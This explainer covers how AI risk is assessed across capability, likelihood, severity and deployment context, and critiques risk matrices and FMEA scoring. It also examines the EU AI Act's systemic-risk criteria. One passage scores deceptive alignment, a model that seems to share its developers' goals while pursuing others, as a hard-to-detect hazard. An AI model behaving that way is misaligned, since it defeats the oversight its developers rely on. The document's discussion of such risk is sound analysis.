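# Judging AI risk on several criteria when no single measure can be trusted

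## Why AI risk is judged on several measures at once

AI risk assessment means working out how much harm an AI model could do, and whether that is too much, before its developer trains it further or releases it. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, do some version of this, as do government institutes and outside researchers. They take their definition of risk from safety engineering, where it means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act and the guidance of NIST, the US standards agency, use the same definition.

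"Taken together" can simply mean multiplied. Suppose analysts list the ways a model could cause harm, give each one a probability p for the coming year and a size s, and add up the products:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes a one-in-a-hundred chance of £10 billion in damage count the same as a certain loss of £100 million. Many people would not treat the two alike, because firms and governments can budget for a steady loss far more easily than for a rare and enormous one. Some assessors therefore keep likelihood and severity separate instead of combining them into a single figure.

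Measuring risk directly requires estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is, and nobody can yet make those estimates reliably for advanced AI. Developers and regulators rely instead on proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for risk, such as a score on a hacking test. Each proxy is flawed in a different way, which is a reason to use several, but somebody must then choose a rule for combining the results before they can be used to make a decision.

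### Four kinds of criteria

A criterion is something an assessor judges a model on. Most criteria in use concern capability, likelihood, severity or deployment context. To see how these differ, suppose a company has trained a model that writes and repairs software well, and its engineers notice that it is also good at breaking into other people's computers.

Capability is what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared its members' published rules on cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most of those rules depend on whether a model can help people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, or can run an attack from start to finish with no human involved. Assessors use the term "uplift" for how much a model adds to what a person could do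 with other available tools, such as a search engine.

Capability is an appealing measure of risk because a company can test for it before anyone outside has used the model. But a capability test does not show how people will use the ability. A hospital's security staff need much the same skill as a ransomware gang, because they have to find a vulnerability before they can patch it.

Likelihood is the chance that somebody uses the model for a successful attack within a given period. It depends on factors that a capability test doesn't measure, including how many people want to attack, what else they could use, and how quickly defenders fix vulnerabilities. But likelihood alone ranks risks poorly. It would put scam emails, which are almost certain on any given day, above a successful attack on a national power grid, which is less likely but would do far more harm.

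Severity is the size of the harm, in lives, money or disruption. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies start from the worst outcomes they can identify and look to precedents such as NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks around the world in 2017. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites the UK's National Risk Register, in which a catastrophic event is one that causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Severity without likelihood rules out very little, because an analyst with enough imagination can connect almost any competent model to a catastrophe. The Forum therefore also asks for a credible pathway to the harm, though it adds that a credible risk can still be unlikely.

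Assessors may also focus on different attackers depending on whether they consider likelihood or severity. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, which may be able to do the most damage. Because novices are numerous, helping them mainly raises the number of attacks, while helping an expert team may hardly change the number but make the worst attack much worse. An assessor who records only "significant uplift" doesn't show which of these effects is expected, and the Forum concedes that companies have not agreed on what "significant" means.

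Deployment context is who can use the model, with what tools and access, and behind which safeguards. The company in the example could offer its model only to vetted security firms and monitor every request. It could also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, but then it could neither monitor the users nor withdraw the model. The risk clearly differs between the two cases, even though the model is equally capable in both. Context is also an incomplete measure of risk, because it can change overnight if a thief copies the weights or a customer connects the model to new hacking tools, and it matters little when the model is too weak to help an attacker.

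### Why direct estimates are unreliable

Some industries set limits on risk itself. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets a lower permitted probability for more severe aircraft failures. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the airplane, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight-hour. The limit is on the order of one in ten million for a failure that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and one in 100,000 for one that causes physical distress and possibly injuries.

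Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an upper limit and a lower target for accident risk in its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014). The yearly risk that accidents at a site kill any given person outside it should not exceed one in 10,000, and the target is one in a million. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the limit is one in 100,000 per year and the target is one in ten million.

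Engineers can work with figures that small because they have decades of good data on how often parts such as pumps and sensors fail, and they can calculate how often those failures coincide. But the FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe, and it considers a purely quantitative analysis generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. For some emergency evacuation equipment, it drops the probability requirement and asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, reasoning that too many factors lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the odds.

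For almost every AI risk, there is too little data to estimate the likelihood of harm from past events. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when developers put numbers on extreme risks, they often rely on expert judgment rather than historical rates. There have been too few severe attacks that depended on an AI model to calculate a rate, and a rate based on last year's models would be a poor guide to the risk from this year's.

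The models are also general-purpose. The same language model may draft contracts and look for software flaws, so analysts have to guess at its uses before they can estimate the harm from any of them. A reactor serves one purpose, and its designers can list the ways it might fail.

Attackers also adapt to the defenses they meet, unlike a worn valve or other failing machine part. A criminal whose request is refused will rephrase it or switch to another model. Defenders adapt too, sometimes with the help of the same model. Any probability that analysts assign to a cyberattack therefore applies only for a short time, because the set of unpatched flaws keeps changing.

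Finally, the tests are incomplete. In capture-the-flag exercises, a common hacking test, the model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The Frontier Model Forum lists several weaknesses. The model receives an explicit goal, which a real intruder often lacks, and it may have seen published solutions during training. Cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, are more realistic but often contain no defenders. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability with better instructions and tools, and developers have no common standard for this. Some of these faults raise the result and others lower it, so an assessor cannot correct for them by always adjusting in the same direction.

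Uncertainties compound when a risk estimate multiplies several inputs. A simple estimate for the AI model in the example would multiply four: the number of groups that would attempt an attack, the share that would use this model, the share of those that would succeed, and the average damage. Suppose the result is £10 million a year and each input could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four errors ran the same way, the true figure could be as low as £120,000 or as high as £810 million. Researchers have begun to build statistical models that handle such uncertainty more carefully, but these still need estimates for their inputs.

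OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants in an expert session at the AI Action Summit in Paris disputed that AI is a special case, objecting that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. This is a fair answer to the claim that a young industry cannot set numerical limits at all. It is weaker support for the idea that anyone could check an AI model against such a limit today, because nuclear engineers could at least test physical parts such as pumps.

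### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer or regulator must take further action. In 2024, Jonas Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation on thresholds, and respondents most often recommended *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung. The paper proposes using three kinds of threshold for different purposes.

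A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's rules set one at 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk, but developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training begins. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for extra safeguards once a model has it. Capability is a better indicator of risk than compute, and testers can assess it more easily than they can estimate risk itself. The paper makes capability thresholds the main trigger for safety measures.

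A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper recommends that companies write down such a rule and use it to help set capability thresholds, but not base release decisions mainly on it.

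For the model in the example, the company would first state how much additional damage from cybercrime would be too much. Its analysts would then work backwards through the steps of an attack to find which ability would push the damage past that level. They might conclude that this would happen once a novice could use the model to break into a well-maintained corporate network, and that ability would become the capability threshold. Later, when a new training run exceeds the compute threshold, the company would test the resulting model for that ability and, if the model has it, add safeguards before release.

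The case for risk thresholds is that they are more principled, because they are defined by the harm people care about. A model's ability to attack corporate networks, by contrast, matters only because of the damage that could follow. Risk thresholds also allow comparison across dangers. A company that accepts a certain chance of a thousand deaths from a cyberattack should be able to explain why it accepts a higher or lower chance of the same toll from a biological weapon, and it can divide its safety budget accordingly.

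The earlier points about data, attackers and tests all count against them by showing that no one can reliably tell whether a model is over the threshold.

 

A company that must keep a risk estimate below a limit has a motive to produce a low estimate. Many experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues shared this worry. Setting a limit on deaths or damage is also a value judgement, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think regulators should ultimately make.

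Their proposal uses risk estimates to set the capability threshold that decides a release, but it is not obvious why estimates too shaky to decide the release directly are good enough for this. The best answer is probably timing. A company can set a capability threshold slowly, with outside experts and a margin for error, while a risk estimate for a finished model arrives when a launch date is near and money is at stake. The uncertainty remains, but people can deal with it under better conditions. If estimates become more reliable, the three authors would give risk thresholds a more direct part in decisions.

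Experts broadly agree. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 379 specialists and received answers from 166, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, respondents agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20) and that capability thresholds should be used to show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21). They supported using risk thresholds as one input to release decisions (1.22) more than using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), which is the distinctive part of the proposal. A strict rule against releasing any model over the risk threshold averaged 0.00. The survey is not fully independent support, since Schuett helped write both the survey and the proposal, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable.

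The Frontier Model Forum has moved close to the proposal but has not adopted all of it. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which cites Koessler and her co-authors, treats compute as at best an initial filter and capability thresholds as an effective compromise between compute and risk. It calls risk thresholds the most directly linked to harm but hard to implement for now, and it does not ask companies to write them down first. It gives more attention to outcome-based thresholds, where a company names an intolerable outcome, describes scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether its model could uniquely enable one of them.

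Four months later the Frontier Model Forum described two decisions made in sequence. A company first checks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. If it does, the company judges whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is low enough for release or further training. In this second decision, the company considers the deployment context, the strength of the safeguards and society's ability to withstand an attack. The Forum's 2026 cyber guidance adds a step near the start, in which the company applies the compute filter and then compares the new model with a reference model to see whether its general capability has materially changed. The companies that write this guidance must also follow it, so their agreement is better evidence of what they find workable than of what is safe enough.

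The Frontier Model Forum has also left open what to compare a model with. A company can compare risk with its level on a fixed date, or count only the risk its model adds to that from tools already available. A fixed baseline is clear but becomes hard to keep if competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. Counting only the added risk can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If ten developers in turn release models that each raise the number of successful attacks by 2 per cent, each model stays within a 5 per cent limit, but the total rises by about 22 per cent.

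### Rules for combining the measures

International commitments have not settled which measures to use. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allow companies to define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". Companies should still take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and keep the thresholds in line with relevant international agreements. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, and make it possible to assess whether a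 model has breached a threshold.

In practice, companies chose capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies. Every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. But the "and/or" in the Seoul text lets companies combine their criteria in quite different ways.

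| Rule | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| All-of | It triggers only when the case meets every criterion. | A bank vault opens only if two managers both turn their keys. |
| Any-of | It triggers when the case meets at least one criterion. | A fire alarm sounds if any detector in the building picks up smoke. |
| Gate | One criterion ends the assessment if the case does not meet it, whatever the other scores. | A learner who fails the eyesight check fails the driving test, however well he or she drives. |
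| Sum or average | Assessors add or average the scores, so a high one can offset a low one. This makes the rule compensatory. | A good essay makes up for a poor exam in a course grade. |
| Product | Assessors multiply the scores, so a zero anywhere makes the result zero. | The rain a roof collects is rainfall times roof area. |
| Filters in sequence | Cheap checks come first, and only the cases that they pick out go on to costlier ones. | An employer reads all the applications, telephones some candidates and interviews a few. |
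| Overall judgement | People weigh all the evidence without a fixed formula. | A jury reaches a verdict. |

Real schemes mix these methods. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung put compute and capability into a sequence of filters. The Frontier Model Forum also starts with filters, but it wants companies to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold by considering several kinds of evidence together, which is overall judgement. The same rule can also be all-of or any-of, depending on whether it is stated for approval or refusal. The FAA approves a design only if it passes every requirement, which is an all-of rule for approval but an any-of rule for refusal, because failing one requirement is enough.

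The rule for combining scores can change the decision even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose assessors rate a hacking model from 1 to 5 and give it 5 for capability, 5 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 1 for deployment context, because only vetted firms can use it. A score of 4 or more meets a criterion, and the company must add extra safeguards if the model meets the overall rule. Under an any-of rule, the capability score alone is enough to require them. An all-of rule would not require them, because likelihood and deployment context score below 4. Neither would averaging, which gives 3.25 against a threshold of 4, or multiplying, which gives 50 against a threshold of 256 (the product of four 4s). If deployment context were a gate, the assessment would end there because its score is too low.

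Now the company decides to publish the weights. The context score goes to 5, and the assessors raise likelihood to 3. The average becomes 4.5 and the product 375, so both rules now trigger safeguards, and the gate no longer stops the assessment. The all-of rule still does not trigger because likelihood is only 3, the score for which the assessors have the least evidence.

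## The likelihood-severity matrix

A risk matrix is a grid that combines two of the four criteria, likelihood and severity. Its rows are bands of likelihood and its columns are bands of severity. Each cell has a level of risk such as low, medium or high, usually with a colour from green to red. The designers set these levels before anyone assesses a hazard. An assessor then picks a row and a column for each hazard and reads the level from that cell.

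The bands can be described in words or numbers. The UK's National Risk Register uses five bands for each axis. Its lowest likelihood band covers chances under 0.2 per cent, and its highest covers chances over 25 per cent. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) explains that each likelihood band covers chances five times as large as the one below. The register's 2025 edition compares threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid.

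### Priority numbers and hazard indices

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list the ways each part could fail, then the causes and effects of each failure. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a ranking, though many practitioners use the shorter name for both. In the version that Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied in hospitals, a team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on three scales and multiplies the results:

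risk priority number = severity × probability × difficulty of detection

The team then works on the failures with the highest numbers first.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply the method to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. They conclude that its extreme criticality score justifies spending heavily on further analysis and safeguards.

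Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objects to using FMEA for AI at all. The method suits hardware parts, which fail at random and at known rates. Software fails because of its design, and a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) instead adapts a hazard risk index from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard. The index has four severity categories, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (mildest), and five frequencies, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In Khlaaf's example, a skin-cancer classifier performs badly on darker skin because its training data left out patients with darker skin. The paper codes this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Developers reassess the code after adding safeguards.

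Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, so that assessors consider the deployment context before choosing a cell. Each cell's code also shows severity and frequency separately, unlike a single number. But someone must still decide whether 1D, a catastrophe with a remote chance of happening, takes priority over 3A, a lesser harm that happens frequently. Khlaaf leaves the method for estimating the frequencies to future research.

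### How a matrix can reverse a ranking

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can mislead even when assessors put every hazard in the right cell. He compared the matrix's risk levels with expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity.

Even a two-by-two matrix can rank one risk above another that has greater expected harm (likelihood multiplied by severity). Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk is rated high if both scores are high, medium if one is, and low if neither is. Risk A has a likelihood of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45, so it is rated low. Risk B has a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.10, so it is rated medium. An assessor who followed the matrix would deal with B first, although A's expected harm is about 3.7 times as great (0.2025 compared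 with 0.055).

B is just over one line and A is just short of both, but the matrix records only which side of each line they fall on. Expected harm can be up to 0.25 in the low cell, up to 0.5 in each of the two medium cells, and from 0.25 to 1 in the high cell. Because these ranges overlap, the levels are guaranteed to rank two hazards correctly only when one is high and the other low. If hazards were spread evenly over the grid, one pair in eight would meet that condition. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10 per cent of pairs.

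A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example that Cox and colleagues built on an earlier edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, so their ratings depend on severity, with the small spill rated a medium risk and the large leak a high one. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The top band has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. A chatbot that gives a harmful answer every week and one that gives a thousand an hour could both count as "frequent".

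Matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be less likely. Cox demonstrates this with the same two-by-two grid and hazards whose likelihood and severity always add up to a fixed total, such as 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on each scale is rated low, and its expected harm is about 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.065. The matrix ranks every other pair of a low and a medium hazard in the wrong order too, because the low ones all have an expected harm of at least 0.125 and the medium ones all have less. Someone who used it to pick the worse hazard in such a pair would always be wrong, while someone who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

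Likelihood and severity are probably often negatively correlated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk managers have made the most serious accidents rarer by working to prevent them. AI misuse seems to follow the same pattern, since scam emails are more common than attacks on power grids but less harmful.

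Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix compressed the range of risks so much that the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. But it never put a real infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. Such a reversal appeared only when the researchers added four invented hazards, calculated from a curve fitted to the data.

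The researchers concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice. Their test was lenient, though. They assigned each disease a severity by judgement, in powers of ten, and used the same values to place it in the matrix and to calculate its "true" risk, so the matrix was bound to agree with the calculated risk to some extent.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox also worked out what a matrix needs to avoid the worst of these errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the blog Eight to Late, explains his reasoning, which rests on three conditions.

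Weak consistency means every hazard in a red cell has greater expected harm than every hazard in a green one. The two-by-two matrix meets this condition.

Betweenness means that a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot move a hazard directly from green to red. The two-by-two matrix violates this rule, because a hazard that rises from 0.49 to 0.51 on both scales moves from green to red while its expected harm rises only from 0.24 to 0.26.

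Consistent colouring means that hazards with equal expected harm have the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because points with equal expected harm lie along a curve and cells have straight sides. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green, and assigns the intermediate colour to cells that overlap with both.

These modest conditions leave designers very little freedom. A red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, for example. A curve of equal expected harm slopes downwards across the shared edge, so some points on the green side lie above it and some on the red side lie below it, and weak consistency fails. It follows that a matrix needs at least three colours. Cox proves further that the whole bottom row and left-hand column must be green, and that the row and column next to them cannot contain any red. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three colours,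 only one pattern is left:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ to 1 | Green | Yellow | Red |
| ⅓ to ⅔ | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 to ⅓ | Green | Green | Green |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one valid pattern, with four red cells in the top right corner. These results assume scales that run evenly from 0 to 1.

Even the approved pattern can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.99 is green, while one with 0.35 on both scales is yellow, although the first has about 2.6 times the expected harm. Many designers do not follow even this pattern. A review of the oil and gas industry in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it covered contained inconsistently coloured matrices, for instance with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

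The green bottom row makes every hazard in the lowest likelihood band a low priority, however severe, which is a problem for anyone worried about catastrophes. To colour a rare catastrophe red, a designer must break one of Cox's conditions or admit that the colours do not represent expected harm. The second option is defensible, since many people give more weight to a rare, enormous loss than to a steady one. But the designer should then state how much extra weight severity gets, because the colours alone do not show it.

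### Why multiplied ranks have no fixed meaning

Many teams number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper's objection is that these are ordinal numbers, which give an order but no distances, like finishing places in a race. The runner in fourth place did not take twice as long as the runner in second. Any other set of numbers in the same order would describe the bands equally well, and Krisper lists several that people use, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Changing from one set to another can change which hazard comes first:

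| Hazard | Likelihood band | Severity band | Product using 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Product using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate failure | Second | Third | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Rare catastrophe | Lowest | Highest | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 16 = 16 |

Nothing about either hazard differs between the last two columns.

Multiplying plain ranks is especially misleading when the bands grow by a constant factor, as they often do. Suppose each axis has five bands, each standing for values ten times as large as the one below. A hazard in the lowest likelihood band and the highest severity band then has roughly the same expected harm as one in the middle band on both axes. Multiplying the ranks gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second, while adding them gives 6 for both. Multiplication therefore underrates hazards that are high on one axis and low on the other, including rare catastrophes.

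The priority number in FMECA, which is the product of the severity, probability and detection scores, has even odder properties. Shebl and colleagues explain that only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. A failure with scores of 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection has a priority number of 192, as does one with scores of 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the mild but frequent failure goes up to 256 and the severe but less frequent one only to 216.

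The deceptive alignment example has a similar difficulty. Touzet and colleagues rate it in words, but a team using ten-point scales might give it 10 for severity, 10 for difficulty of detection and 1 for occurrence. The product is 100, a tenth of the maximum and less than the 125 for a failure that scores 5 on all three. If the team gives occurrence a 2 instead, the product is 200 and deceptive alignment ranks higher. The high priority that Touzet and colleagues give the problem is reasonable, but it comes from their judgement about severity and detection, not from multiplying scores.

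### Rare catastrophes with guessed likelihoods

The choice between a 1 and a 2 for occurrence matters more because nobody can check it. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the likelihood is a guess, and the matrix doesn't show how wide the guess is. An expert might believe that the chance is between one in a million and one in a thousand. If each band spans a factor of ten, that range covers three bands, but the expert has to choose one cell. The matrix then displays the guess the same way it would display a measured frequency.

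The lowest likelihood band is often the widest in relative terms, because it extends down to zero. In the National Risk Register's scheme, a one-in-a-million chance of a £100 billion loss would share a cell with a 0.19 per cent chance of the same loss, although the expected harm is £100,000 in the first case and £190 million in the second. Analysts can avoid this by recording a range of probabilities instead of a rank, as statistical risk models do.

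A matrix also offers little help in deciding what to do about the risks it ranks. Cox argues that the categories cannot guide spending effectively. They leave out the cost of reducing each risk, and a company might remove a yellow risk in an afternoon but spend years on a red one with little effect. Assessors also cannot add risks up, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one, according to the international standard on risk assessment, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote. If a series of risks all fall in green cells, assessors could therefore miss the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

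### The case for keeping matrices

Julian Talbot (2018), a defender of matrices, argues that they produce timely results in a workshop, display complicated information concisely and focus decision-makers on the highest priorities. He adds that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot accepts Cox's conclusions but says that Cox's examples are poorly designed and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix. This reply is fair but limited, because Cox's theorem also covers larger grids and the oil and gas papers suggest that poor design is common.

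Sutherland and colleagues directly tested the claim that matrices communicate well, in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK. In the first, 1,426 participants saw hypothetical flood risks either in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph of text, and answered 18 questions that required comparing the risks. The average score was 7.60 with a standard matrix and 7.21 with text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants averaged slightly more, 7.75, with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right.

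The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, varied the labels on the bands. The researchers told everyone that each band stood for values five times as large as the one before. People who saw labels from 1 to 5 scored 7.61 on average, and people who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 scored 10.39. So ordinary ranks mislead readers as well as distorting the arithmetic, and better labels are an easy improvement. But the group with the better labels still got more than two-fifths of the questions wrong.

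Colour can distort decisions too. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, found in other studies that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another. This bias was strongest among highly numerate people. The group recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform.

These experiments tested how people read a matrix that somebody else had filled in. The best source of evidence on how people fill one in is the hospital work on FMEA by Shebl and colleagues. They recruited two teams, 14 staff in all, from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Each team separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams agreed on the main steps of the process. But according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, they did not reach similar conclusions about what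 could go wrong and how severe it would be.

Shebl and colleagues then checked the teams' results against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had listed. The teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also gave much higher severity scores.

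Two teams and 22 incidents are a small sample, and incident reports are a poor measure of the truth because staff do not report everything. The teams were also scoring effects they imagined, while the reports described effects that staff had seen. Still, the teams were professionals scoring a routine they knew well, and AI developers would probably not agree more closely about failures that nobody has yet seen.

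A likelihood-severity matrix takes much less work than a full FMEA, which makes it attractive as a first screen. During the six-month hospital trial in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight assessments. They dropped seven of the other topics because participants lacked time.

When a matrix is used to screen risks, the worst mistake is rating a serious risk green, because nobody looks at it again. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices as long as the results inform decisions but don't determine them. An AI company could follow that advice by doing a fuller analysis of every hazard in the top severity band, whatever likelihood its staff have guessed. For this to work, the company would have to be strict about what belongs in that band.

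## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. It sets extra duties for the most powerful ones, which it calls models with systemic risk. The amount of compute used to train a model usually determines whether it belongs to this class. If it does, the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must judge whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. Providers base this judgment on tests of capability and on estimates of the likelihood and severity of harm, which they may present as a risk matrix.

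### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act defines "systemic risk" as a danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The danger must also have a significant impact on the EU, either because the model reaches many users or because it could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the law relies on proxies.

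The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the text on the European Commission's website, sets an any-of rule in which a model enters the class by meeting either of two conditions. The first is that it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors establish with technical tools such as benchmarks. The second is that the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

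High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This standard moves whenever a better model appears, and a company cannot check it before training. The law therefore adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for language models gives a sense of the scale:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

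Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Two trillion more tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, though the two versions would have nearly the same capabilities. Risk matrices have the same weakness, because two nearly identical risks can fall into different cells.

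Providers can contest the presumption. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will, and can argue at the same time that their model is an exception. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines require them to base that argument on the model's capabilities. A provider could cite weak results on difficult benchmarks, but a promise to sell only to vetted customers would presumably not be enough. If so, a provider could not get a model out of the class by showing that it has few users, even though having many users can help bring a model into it.

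The presumption also requires the provider of a model above the threshold to show that the model is weak, and leaves it to the Commission to notice strong models below the threshold.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission adds a model to the class by decision, it must consider the seven criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024).

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Number attached |
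|---|---|---|
| Size | How many parameters the model has | None |
| Data | The quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | None |
| Compute | Training operations, or estimates of cost, time or energy | None in the annex, though Article 51 has 10²⁵ |
| Inputs and outputs | Whether the model handles text, images or special material such as biological sequences, and what counts as state of the art for each | None |
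| Tested abilities | Benchmark results, the range of tasks it can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | None |
| Business reach | Whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market | 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| End users | How many people have registered to use it | None |

Business reach is the only criterion with its own numerical threshold. Once a model has 10,000 business users, the law presumes that it has a high impact on the market. To find that it poses systemic risk, the Commission would still have to conclude that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. An assistant for small-business accounts could easily pass 10,000 users, while a hacking model sold to fifty security firms would fall far short.

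The annex gives the criteria no weights and does not set how many a model must meet, so the Commission makes an overall judgement. This helps with unusual cases, such as a small model for designing biological sequences that has few users but worries biologists. A points system built around chatbots would probably miss it. But a provider whose model falls below the compute threshold cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it. One criterion may be enough. In its guidance on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, the AI Act Service Desk explains that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

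The seven criteria also provide fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so an official who counted size, data and compute separately would be counting nearly the same thing three times. If a developer trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one, all three measures may be low even though the model performs much better than its size suggests. Tested ability is the criterion most likely to reveal this error. The counts of business users and end users also overlap, since both measure reach. The list does not include likelihood or severity, the two parts of risk, although the other criteria may suggest something about them.

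### Whether to raise the compute threshold

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law. In a Q&A, the European Commission (2024) said it might adjust the threshold or add others so that the test continued to identify the most advanced models.

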